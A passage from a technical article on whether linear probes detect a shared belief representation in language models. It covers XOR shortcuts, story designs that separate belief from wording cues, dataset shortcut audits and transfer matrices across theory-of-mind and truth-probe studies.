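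No linear rule on $u$ and $r$ can compute Noor's label, as in the earlier example with two activations of $+1$ or $-1$. The best linear rule gets three of the four rows right, an accuracy of 75%, which is also the baseline against which Zhu and colleagues tested their best attention heads. Logistic regression would usually do worse, because on a balanced set its training loss is lowest when both weights are zero, which leaves it guessing.

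The four-way probe doesn't have this limitation. It computes a separate score for each of the four rows and picks the highest. Plotted with $u$ on one axis and $r$ on the other, the rows are the corners of a square, and a weighted sum can single out any one corner. For the corner with $u = a$ and $r = b$, one suitable score is

$$s_{ab} = k\left[(2a-1)(2u-1) + (2b-1)(2r-1)\right],$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. This score is linear in $u$ and $r$. At the matching corner it equals $2k$, at the two neighbouring corners 0, and at the opposite corner $-2k$. With $k = 2$, the probe gives the correct class a probability of $e^4 / (e^4 + 2 + e^{-4}) \approx 0.96$.

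A four-way probe can therefore identify the right class, and with it Noor's label, even if the model represents only whether she missed the change and whether the statement is true. Picking the highest of four scores is a nonlinear step, so the probe can combine these two facts in a way that a single weighted sum cannot. High four-way accuracy is thus not evidence that the model has a belief variable, though it may have one.

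The shortcut also affects steering. For the class "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle", the score above has a weight of $+2k$ on $u$ and $-2k$ on $r$. Adding the corresponding vector would push the model towards "she missed the change" and "the statement is not really true". This should improve false-belief answers and damage some true-belief answers, even if the model had no representation of what Noor believes. Zhu and colleagues traced their directions back to the words that influence them most. These words describe the event that changes the world, whether the character noticed it, her desire and her first action. All of them should matter for a belief variable, but the first two also determine $u$ and $r$.

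A two-way probe for Noor's label is more informative if its accuracy is clearly above 75%, which requires a third feature that carries the XOR of $u$ and $r$. Adding this feature puts the four classes at the corners of a tetrahedron, so a plane can separate any two of them from the other two.

That third feature may not be belief. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that linear probes on Llama-2-13B could recover the XOR of unrelated features, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". One commenter suggests that the XOR is a by-product of the model representing each feature slightly differently depending on the other, a difference that a probe can exploit. The effect may not be universal. A second commenter combined "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews in another model and got above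 90% accuracy on each feature separately but no more than 75% on their XOR, though the commenter had low confidence in the result. This evidence is informal, but one of BigToM's features is also the presence of a "not", so a belief probe could be detecting an incidental XOR.

Transfer from Forward Belief to Forward Action doesn't rule out either shortcut. The same sentence determines $u$ in both tasks, and $r$ changes only from whether the statement fits reality to whether the action fits reality.

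### Stories that separate belief from $u$ and $r$

The link between $u$ and the wording is the easiest to break. BigToM's false-belief stories typically end with a sentence containing "does not see", "does not notice" or "does not feel", so a probe could predict $u$ from the negation. Researchers can remove the negation by having the character be absent during the change. For example, Noor goes out to the terrace, and the coworker swaps the milk while she is away. Researchers can also add a negation to stories where the belief is true. BigToM includes a control in which an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the swap. If the story adds that Noor does not notice the musician, a probe that relies on "does not" will wrongly predict that she is mistaken about the milk.

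Making Noor absent removes only the wording, because she has still missed the swap. To break the link between $u$ and her belief, researchers can have her miss the swap and then learn about it from the coworker. She then has a true belief despite missing the swap, so the XOR rule mislabels both statements.

A lie has the reverse effect. Suppose that nobody touches the pitcher, but the coworker tells Noor that he has replaced the oat milk with almond milk, and she believes him. She missed no change, so $u = 0$, and the rule wrongly predicts that her beliefs match reality. Her belief also differs from what the pitcher held when she last looked, which was oat milk.

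But redefining $u$ as "the protagonist is wrong" would still rescue the rule. With only two possible contents, oat and almond, a person who is wrong about one must believe the other, so this version works however the false belief came about. A model could then get every label right with a general marker for being mistaken, without representing what the person believes. Adding a third possible content fixes this. Suppose a jug labeled soy has held oat milk all along, Noor has only read the label, and a jug of almond milk stands next to it.

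| Story | Statement | $u$ (missed a change) | $r$ | Prediction from $u \neq r$ | Noor's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coworker lies about a swap | Oat milk | 0 | 1 | true | false |
| The coworker lies about a swap | Almond milk | 0 | 0 | false | true |
| The jug has the wrong label | Soy milk | 0 | 0 | false | true |
| The jug has the wrong label | Almond milk | 0 | 0 | false | false |

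The last two rows have the same $u$ and the same $r$ but different labels, so no function of $u$ and $r$ can give both the correct label. Redefining $u$ as "is wrong" doesn't help, since Noor is wrong in both rows. The story also needs to mention the almond milk, because otherwise a probe could reject the third content merely because it had not come up.

In the original story, Noor's false belief describes an earlier state of the world, so a record of past states would be enough to produce it. The story about the label also rules out this alternative, because her belief about soy milk was never true.

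Psychologists already have tasks of this kind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes "unexpected transfer" tasks, such as the Sally-Anne test, from "unexpected contents" tasks, in which a container holds something other than what a person would expect. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) adapts both types for language models, as false-recommendation and false-label tasks. Gandhi and colleagues reprint expert-written examples, including one about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate".

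Researchers should check the wording before they borrow these items. The popcorn story says that Sam "cannot see what is inside the bag", so a probe trained on "does not see" could still get the right answer. BigToM has a story about a baker, Isabela, who takes a bag of flour that her assistant has put where the powdered sugar belongs. The bag never contained sugar, so her belief was never true, and a probe can't identify it by tracking what used to be true. But the story ends by saying that she "does not notice the flour", and a probe could still rely on that wording.

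A probe that relies on a shortcut should do worse than chance on a target task that reverses the shortcut. On the false-belief version of the lie story, a probe that had learned the XOR rule would score 0%. Averaging this score with the one from the true-belief version would hide the failure, so researchers should report the two versions separately.

Truth probes show a comparable effect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, and they were nearly perfect on their own domains. But a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on five other types of truth, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed that training on one narrow domain did not find. For belief, this favours a source task that mixes missed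 changes, lies and absences, with wrong labels held back as the target.

### False photographs and false signs

All of the stories so far contain a believer. Developmental psychologists also use stories that have the same structure as a false-belief task but concern an object that represents something. In the false-photograph task, someone takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the question is what the picture shows. In the false-sign task, a sign gives the location of something that has since moved. The ToMi story about the potato can be rewritten in both ways:

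| Task | What happens | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Abigail sees the potato in the suitcase and leaves. Carter moves it to the envelope. | Where does Abigail think the potato is? |
| False photograph | A camera photographs the potato in the suitcase. Carter moves it to the envelope. | Where is the potato in the photograph? |
| False sign | A card on the wall gives the suitcase as the potato's place. Carter moves it to the envelope and leaves the card as it is. | Where is the potato according to the card? |

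Each has a matching true version, in which Abigail watches the move, the camera takes its picture afterwards, or Carter updates the card. The XOR structure is the same, with $u = 1$ if the photograph or card is out of date. A belief-specific direction should not transfer to the photograph and card tasks. If a direction transfers to them as well as to other belief stories, it probably tracks something broader, such as outdated information or the difference between a representation and reality.

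The sign is the closer match to a belief, because an outdated sign is wrong about how things are now, as Abigail is, while an outdated photograph still correctly shows how things were when someone took it. A direction for "an earlier state of the world" should therefore transfer to photographs, and one for "misrepresents the present" should transfer better to signs than to photographs. But sign stories invite the reader to imagine someone reading the sign and forming a false belief. Leaving other people out reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

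If a belief probe fails to transfer to photograph stories, that alone is weak evidence that it is specific to belief, because those stories also differ from belief stories in vocabulary. Researchers also need new belief stories whose wording differs just as much from the source task, and an in-task ceiling for each target, meaning the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on that target. Suppose the ceiling is 90% on both targets and chance is 50%. If a transferred probe scores 80% on the new belief stories and 55% on the photograph stories, it recovers $30/40 = 75\%$ of the possible gain on the first and $5/40 = 12.5\%$ on the second. That difference would support a belief-specific direction. Scores of 80% and 78% would not, because the probe would transfer almost equally well to both.

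Broad transfer would still be an interesting result. A mind might represent beliefs using the same general capacity it uses to keep track of what signs and pictures represent. A model that did this would have an abstract variable for represented content in general, and calling it a belief variable would claim too much.

### Competence on both tasks

A failed transfer is uninformative if the model cannot do the target task. The model may have a general belief variable but set it incorrectly because it misreads the story. Before steering, Mistral-7B answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly for 31% of stories in Forward Belief, 26% in Forward Action and 16% in Backward Belief. Independent guesses between two options would get both right 25% of the time, so on this measure the model was barely better than guessing on the first two tasks and worse on the third.

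Belief may still be decodable in such a model, as it was in Mistral-7B, but researchers can draw conclusions from a failure only if the model is competent at the task. They can use a more capable model or restrict the analysis to stories where the model gets both versions right. The second option can leave few stories to analyze. With BigToM's 200 stories and a success rate of 16%, only 32 would remain.

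The model can also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief tasks that remove the false belief, such as making the bag transparent. Models that still attribute a false belief seem to have learned only a pattern. Gandhi and colleagues object that the mistake may instead be about transparent objects. GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when researchers added a line saying that the character can see through the object. Adding such a line is an easy way to separate the two explanations before probing.

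### High scores from shortcuts

Doing well on a dataset does not show that the model answered by tracking beliefs, because the dataset may have its own shortcuts. Two studies illustrate how much this can matter. In both, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that a program could check, then tested it on theory-of-mind tasks outside its training set.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of three datasets, using 900 training examples from each, which gave seven models. Hi-ToM contains templated stories about people moving objects between rooms, FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM contains stories generated to be difficult for models. They held out Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters,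 and a fourth dataset, OpenToM.

Scores on the training datasets rose sharply. The untrained model, prompted to reason step by step, answered 27% of FANToM's true-or-false belief questions correctly, and training on FANToM alone raised this to 91.5%. On OpenToM, however, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on FANToM from 27% to 14.5%.

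The list questions are especially relevant to transfer because they use the same conversations as the FANToM training questions and depend on the same facts about who knows what, but require the model to name every character who knows something. The untrained model scored 43%, the model trained only on FANToM 40.9%, and the best of the seven 45.9%. Sarangi and Salam conclude that training did not produce a representation of the characters' beliefs that the model could use for different questions. Listing is also harder than judging one case, since a single wrong name makes the whole answer wrong, so the format could explain part of the failure.

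Hi-ToM gave the strangest results. The table shows percentage accuracy on each order of question for the untrained model and for models trained on selected orders.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
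| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the last row did best on the fourth-order questions, although it had not been trained on them and they should be the hardest. Sarangi and Salam infer that it had learned a pattern in the templates.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such patterns directly. They showed a language model a small sample of solved questions, asked it to propose shortcuts, turned each proposal into a simple program and ran it on other questions. They flagged a dataset if a program scored at least 20 percentage points above both guessing and always giving the most common answer, or if superficial features such as option length were too informative about the correct answer. They flagged four of eight datasets: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi. The first three are the datasets Sarangi and Salam trained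 on.

In Hi-ToM, the rule is to answer with the object's location when the outermost character (A in "A thinks that B thinks") leaves. It gets 95% of all questions right and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. Since this location is where A last saw the object, the rule uses only A's first-order belief and none of the nested beliefs. A first-order belief direction could therefore appear to transfer to fourth-order questions without any representation of beliefs about beliefs. The rule doesn't explain everything in the table. It should also work on most first-order questions, but the model trained only on fourth-order questions fell to 35% on those.

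The other datasets have cruder patterns. In ExploreToM, two rules together reach 87%: if the question asks for a room, name the only or most prominent room, and if it asks for a container, name the last one mentioned. When a FANToM question asks whether someone knows something, answering "yes" if the person's name appears in a short extract of the conversation is right 85% of the time. The ToMi rules instead answer questions about where the object really is or was at the beginning, so they inflate a model's overall score but do not show that the belief questions have a shortcut.

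Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62% to 94–96% on ExploreToM, depending on the training method, but fell from 43.6% to about 34–35% on Hi-ToM. Supervised training on correct answers produced the same pattern as reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training data caused it.

Training on OpenToM, which passed the audit, went better. The researchers compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on OpenToM from 46.4% to 89.1%, while supervised training reached 83.1%. The table shows results on two datasets that the models had not trained on.

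| Model | ToMATO (conversations) | ExploreToM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised training on OpenToM | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenToM | 70.4% | 71.0% |

These gains are real but modest. The larger one is on ExploreToM, which Zhong and colleagues flagged for shortcuts, so it is unclear how much of it reflects better reasoning about minds. The 2.9-point gain on ToMATO is easier to interpret because that dataset passed the audit, although Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some shortcuts.

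They also had GPT-5 change a few words in each story so that the correct answer flipped, for example from "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, these changes lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model given supervised training. If $A$ is the accuracy before the change and $B$ the accuracy after it, the model must get at least $(A + B - 1)/A$ of the originally correct stories right after the change as well. This lower bound is 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for supervised training. Scoring the stories in pairs is a stricter check of competence than a single average, because a model that ignores the changed words cannot get both versions right.

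Neither study examined activations, so neither shows whether Qwen2.5 had a shared belief variable before or after training. A model could have one and still learn a shortcut if the shortcut earned the reward more reliably. The studies do show that good scores on two theory-of-mind datasets can come from different rules, and that a single easy rule can give the right answer on most of a dataset.

Zhong and colleagues' audit is easy to adapt to pairs of tasks. Before training a probe, researchers can collect candidate rules for the source task, run each unchanged on the target task, and record the best score. They can do the same with a small classifier given only superficial features, such as negations, the order in which containers appear, $u$ and $r$. The transferred belief probe then has to beat these scores, not just chance.

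## Testing whether a belief probe reads other tasks

To test transfer, researchers can train a probe on the source task, freeze its weights, and measure how well it predicts belief labels on the target task. Whether the result is meaningful depends on seemingly minor choices, such as how to split the stories and which layer to use.

### The procedure

1. Turn every task into stories followed by statements. BigToM's two answer options become two statements, so each story yields four items, as Noor's does. For Forward Action, the statements are actions. For Backward Belief, the character's action goes into the story and the statements are about her belief. In a ToMi story, Evelyn leaves the cellar before Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the statement "Look for the belt in the bathtub" counts as true for Evelyn and false for the oracle.
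2. Split the data by story, so that all four items of a story land on the same side.
3. Run the model on each item and record the activations at the last token of the statement. If every statement ends in a full stop, that token is the same for all labels.
4. Fit one probe per layer, or one per attention head, on the source task's training stories.
5. Choose a layer or head using the source task's validation stories.
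6. Freeze the probe and apply it to the target items.
7. Fit a fresh probe on the target task at the same place in the model. Its accuracy on new target stories is the in-task ceiling.
8. Repeat with every task as the source, and enter the scores in a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target.

The second step matters because splitting by item can push protagonist accuracy below chance and inflate oracle accuracy. Suppose the training set contains Noor's true-belief version with the oat-milk statement, which is false for her, and the validation set contains her false-belief version with the same statement, which is now true for her. A probe that relies only on the statement's wording will give the same answer both times and get the second item wrong. The oracle's label is the same in both versions, so a probe trained on oracle labels can get the second item right without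 using the story.

Bortoletto and colleagues found below-chance protagonist accuracy in the early layers of all their models. They attribute this to overfitting, and when they cut training to fewer than 10 iterations on Llama-2-7B-chat, the probes scored at chance. They also point out that the code of Zhu and colleagues raises every below-chance accuracy to 50%, which hides the effect. But a probe that had only overfitted should score about 50% on new stories, not less, so anyone who repeats these experiments should check how items from the same story are divided between the training and test sets.

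Both teams use logistic regression for the fourth step. With 4,096 activations per item and only a few hundred items, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly. Regularisation chooses among them by adding a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \left[ y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - \hat{y}_i) \right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler option is the difference of means between true and false items, which has no settings to tune. It also has a useful property on a balanced BigToM set. Noor misses the swap in half of the items that are true for her and in half of those that are false for her, so a feature that only tracks whether she missed it cancels out. A feature that only tracks reality cancels out in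 the same way.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a small neural network with one hidden layer as the probe, which generally raised accuracy. A transfer test should use only linear probes, because a nonlinear probe can itself compute the XOR from Section 3.

### Choosing a layer without looking at the target

Computing the transfer score at every layer and reporting only the best one inflates the result. Suppose there are 200 balanced target items and no transfer. A single probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent probes would score about 57% on average, and the best of 1,024, the number of attention heads in Mistral-7B, about 61%. Real heads aren't independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still be mistaken for weak transfer.

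Choosing the layer on source data avoids this problem but relies on one of the four assumptions from Section 2, that belief is available at the same layer in both tasks. With a third task, researchers could find the layer at which a Forward Belief probe transfers best to Forward Action, then use that layer for ToMi without looking at any ToMi labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, and the type of probe, by cross-domain performance on its own truth datasets. Its transfer scores between those datasets are therefore probably a little optimistic, although its scores on other honesty benchmarks are not affected in the same way.

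### Refitting the threshold, with a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a probe on Forward Belief and applies it, without retraining, to 200 ToMi items, half of them true for the protagonist. The probe gets 96 of the 100 true items right but only 28 of the 100 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 62%. It labels 168 of the 200 items true, which suggests that ToMi items score higher along the belief direction than BigToM items do.

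The researcher keeps the weights and moves only the threshold. Now the probe gets 74 items of each kind right, an accuracy of 74%. A probe that the researcher trains on ToMi itself gets 80%. Chance is 50%, so the transferred probe recovers

$$\frac{74 - 50}{80 - 50} = 0.8$$

of the available signal. With the old threshold, the figure would have been 0.4.

Moving the threshold cannot create a signal, because if true and false items had the same distribution of scores, every threshold would give about 50% accuracy. Choosing the new threshold requires some information about the target task. A few labelled items from outside the test set are enough, and if half of the items are true, the median score can serve as the threshold without any labels. The researcher can instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. It doesn't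 depend on a threshold, and chance is 0.5.

The full matrix for this example also uses invented numbers. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy after the threshold is adjusted, and the diagonal shows the in-task ceilings.

| Source task | Forward Belief | Forward Action | ToMi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward Belief | 85 | 78 | 74 |
| Forward Action | 80 | 82 | 70 |
| ToMi | 58 | 56 | 80 |

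The matrix is lopsided because the Forward Belief probe does well on all three tasks, while the ToMi probe is close to chance on BigToM. The ToMi probe has probably learned something peculiar to ToMi, such as who exited last. A researcher who had tried only transfer from ToMi to BigToM would have missed the shared direction in the first row and concluded that the model has none. Low scores throughout a column would instead suggest a problem with the target task. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may represent the belief at another layer or word position.

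Chance is often too low a baseline for judging a probe. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple inputs can already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. In one experiment, small transformers combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When he changed the kind of data, the share of variance that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, while the representation held up. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82.

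For a belief probe, the floor could be the score of the classifier from Section 3 that uses only superficial features. If that classifier scored 65% on ToMi in the example above, the transferred probe would recover $(74 - 65)/(80 - 65) = 0.6$ of the gap instead of 0.8. Garg's ceiling would be close to 100%, because a story's text determines what the character believes. The in-task ceiling is lower because it measures how accurately a linear probe can read beliefs from this model's activations, which is the right comparison for testing whether two tasks share a direction.

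### Zhu and colleagues: the diagonal of the matrix

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads. The table shows the best head for each kind of label in Forward Belief, with percentage accuracies averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Label | Layer of best head | Accuracy | True-belief items | False-belief items | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
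| Oracle | 14 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 50 |
| Protagonist | 10 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 50 |
| Both at once (four-way) | 12 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 25 |

Many heads across the model encode the oracle's label, but most predict the protagonist's label no better than chance. DeepSeek-7B-Chat has the same bias towards the oracle. On ToMi, too, most of its heads predict the oracle's label accurately, and a few in the middle layers also distinguish the protagonist's labels.

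The protagonist result is real but modest. In the main results, a group of heads exceeds 80% accuracy, but the best average over 100 splits is 78.3%. Some drop is normal when researchers pick the best of many heads on a single split. The 95% confidence interval, 77.4% to 79.2%, covers only the variation between splits of the same stories. Zhu and colleagues tested the model's answers on 100 of BigToM's 200 stories, which left at most 100 for the probes, so the uncertainty about new stories must be larger.

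They compared the top ten heads with a 75% baseline and corrected the p-values for ten tests. But they chose those ten from 1,024 heads, and correcting for all 1,024 would multiply the p-values by about another hundred. The best protagonist head would still be significant, while the weakest of the ten, at around 76.5%, would not.

The best heads for different labels are also in different layers. All ten top protagonist heads are in layer 10, while the top four-way heads are in layers 12 to 16. The four-way probe therefore doesn't simply read the protagonist's label from the same heads as the two-way probe. As Section 3 showed, the two facts $u$ (she missed the change) and $r$ (the statement fits reality) are enough for four-way accuracy. A head that encoded $r$ with 98% accuracy and $u$ with 81%, with independent errors, would score $0.98 \times 0.81 \approx 79\%$.

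All of these scores belong on the diagonal of the matrix. To compare tasks, Zhu and colleagues trained new probes on each one and found that largely the same heads did well, with four-way accuracy per head correlating at 0.86 between BigToM and ToMi. The directions were moderately similar between the two datasets and more similar among the three BigToM tasks. The team then used the Forward Belief directions for steering, but did not report how well a frozen Forward Belief probe predicts labels on Forward Action, Backward Belief or ToMi.

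### Why correlations and cosines are not enough

A correlation between head accuracies shows that the information for both tasks is in the same places, but not that it is encoded in the same way. In Section 1's example, a model stores belief in one number for Forward Belief questions and in another for Forward Action questions. If both numbers belong to the same head, a probe trained on that head for either task will score perfectly on that task and at chance on the other.

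The correlation can also be high simply because heads fall into broad groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's heads are in early layers and average 30% accuracy on both tasks, while the other half are in middle layers and average 60%. Within each group, accuracy on each task has a standard deviation of 6 points and is unrelated to accuracy on the other. The correlation over all heads is then $15^2 / (15^2 + 6^2) \approx 0.86$, entirely because of the difference between early and middle layers. One could rule this out by computing the correlation within a single layer.

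Similar directions are better evidence, because they bear on how the model encodes belief. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A head in Mistral-7B has 128 activations, and two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be well above chance.

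But the cosine treats all activations alike, even those that hardly vary. Take two activations, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, and two probes with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Their cosine is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so they look almost opposite. In practice, the first activation dominates both scores, and the probes mostly agree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* corrects for this by weighting with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

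$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

In the example, with uncorrelated activations, the formula gives $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9) \approx 0.83$. This value is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of truth datasets, this correlation explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

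The fit is impressive, but it follows partly from the study's setup. The in-domain probes were nearly perfect, so agreeing with the target's own probe was almost the same as getting the labels right. With a ceiling of 78%, two belief probes have more room to agree with each other and both be wrong. Anyone who has a source probe and labelled target data can also just run the frozen test.

Transfer can also be strong when two subspaces overlap only modestly. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han compare beliefs that the text states outright with beliefs that the reader must infer from what a character saw. They found an eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of belief. The two subspaces overlapped in only about three dimensions, and only partly (cosines of 0.53 to 0.59). Yet in the base models, interventions through either subspace controlled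 the other kind of belief at 74% to 97% of full strength. The "moderate similarity" between BigToM and ToMi could therefore occur with anything from good transfer to none.

### Bortoletto and colleagues: more models, the same dataset

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Probes for the oracle's label reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest Pythia, and close to 100% within the first few layers of the larger models. Such a high score from so small a model suggests a cue in the wording. In BigToM, the statement that fits reality always describes the situation after the change. That change is often for the worse, as when flowers wilt, tomatoes get crushed, or an oyster turns out to be empty, so a probe can score well by detecting which statement describes a bad outcome.

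The protagonist's label became decodable only in the middle layers, and accuracy varied much more between models. It reached around 80% for Llama-2-13B and about 60% for Pythia-12B, a gap that Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to Llama-2's training on nearly seven times as much text. Fine-tuning had an even larger effect on the smaller models, raising accuracy by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and up to 26 for Pythia-6.9B. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B outperformed the base Llama-2-13B. Fine-tuning made little difference for Llama-2-70B.

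The paper also fits curves to each model's best accuracy, using a logarithmic function of model size for the base models and a linear one for the Llama-2 chat models. Each Llama-2 curve is fitted to three models, and a curve with two free parameters will nearly always fit three rising points well. The Llama-2 curves therefore don't support predictions about larger models.

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two control experiments on their probes. In the first, described in Section 1, probes retrained on shuffled labels scored at chance. This rules out probes that score well by memorising items. The test is easy to pass, though, because random labels on the training stories don't predict random labels on other stories. Any probe retrained this way should score at chance unless the same items appear in both training and testing.

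More importantly, shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the story. The shuffled labels no longer match Noor's belief or the words "does not see". A probe that relied entirely on the wording would also drop to chance, so the control cannot show whether a probe reads belief or wording.

A natural improvement would be to shuffle labels only among items that share the same cues. If accuracy fell, the probe must have used something beyond those cues. This test is impossible in BigToM because all items with the same $u$ and $r$ have the same protagonist label, and shuffling within these groups changes nothing. Adding the lies and wrong labels from Section 3 would make it possible, since items with the same $u$ and $r$ could then have different labels.

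In the second control, the team reduced the activations to their principal components, the main axes of variation, before training the probes. They kept 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 components and generally recovered most of the accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the full activations have. This makes overfitting a less likely explanation for the probes' accuracy. It also suggests using principal components in transfer tests, because a probe limited to the main axes has less opportunity to rely on quirks of the source task. But a main axis in BigToM may well represent "she missed the change", since the character misses the change in half of the stories and not in the other half.

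The most relevant experiment for transfer is a set of four changes to the prompt. None of them alters what the character believes.

| Change | What the prompt contains | Effect on protagonist accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | generally lower |
| Misleading | An extra statement from an unrelated story | lower in all models |
| Time Specification | A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | generally lower |
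| Initial Belief | A sentence giving the character's original belief | higher |

Oracle accuracy stayed high throughout, though it dropped to about 95% with the misleading statement. The drop for Time Specification surprised Bortoletto and colleagues, who had expected the note to help. The gain for Initial Belief is easier to explain, because in false-belief stories the original belief is also the final one, so the added sentence gives the answer almost word for word. The sentence should help less in true-belief stories, where the original belief is out of date. Separate scores for the two conditions would test this.

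It is unclear from the paper whether the team trained new probes for each prompt or reused the original ones, and the three drops mean different things in each case. If they trained new probes, the changed prompts made belief harder to decode, and the in-task ceiling fell. If they reused the original probes, the belief information may have been intact but in a different direction, and the experiment would count as a small transfer test that partly failed. In either case, ten random tokens are a much smaller change than the move from BigToM to ToMi. Bortoletto and colleagues list their use of a single dataset as a limitation.

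### What happened to truth probes

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trains truth probes on each of several tasks and tests them on the others, a comparison that is still missing for belief. Its main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in 2024, answered questions from seven datasets. The researchers labelled each answer correct or incorrect and trained probes on the activations at the end of the answer. Probes trained on three datasets of factual questions worked on one another's datasets. Probes trained on biology questions or on either of two sets of arithmetic problems mostly worked only on the dataset they were trained on.

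The paper's title overstates the result. Orthogonal directions have a cosine of 0, but Azizian and colleagues call probes near-orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would be considerable overlap. The pair of probes that transferred best had a cosine above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine explains about a third of the variation in transfer.

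Their follow-up experiments are harder to dismiss. A probe trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions. Adding data from other tasks did not produce a general truth detector, and neither did using a more complex, nonlinear probe.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* disputes the conclusion that no general direction exists. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of general and domain-specific directions, and if the domain-specific part dominates, the probe fails to transfer even though a general direction exists. Probes transferred well among the paper's five types of truth, which range from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained jointly on all domains worked even where pairwise transfer had failed, as Section 3 described.

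A probe trained jointly on several tasks can succeed on all of them even if the model has no shared representation. In the earlier example, the model has one number for Forward Belief and another for Forward Action. If each number is zero during the other task, a probe with weights $(1, 1)$ is perfect on both. Azizian and colleagues found something very similar when they trained on all seven datasets at once, which worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes. A joint probe is evidence for an abstract variable only if it also succeeds on a task it was not trained on. For belief, this means training on missed changes, absences and lies together, then testing on wrong labels.

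The two papers also measure different things. Azizian and colleagues measure whether the model's own answer is correct, which depends on recall for a trivia question and on arithmetic for a word problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* mostly uses ready-made statements that are true or false. These are closer to the belief experiments, where the label always means that the statement is true as far as the character knows. For that reason, belief should have a better chance of transferring than correctness did.

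Transfer may also fail when the prompt changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness made the truth directions for simple factual statements almost perpendicular to those found without it. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a direction from science questions helped Qwen and Gemma models choose answers on other factual tasks, but made their choices worse than no intervention on tasks about commonsense coherence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the science direction improved accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points. A direction from TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 to 52 points, and this in-task ceiling is needed to see how far the science direction falls short.

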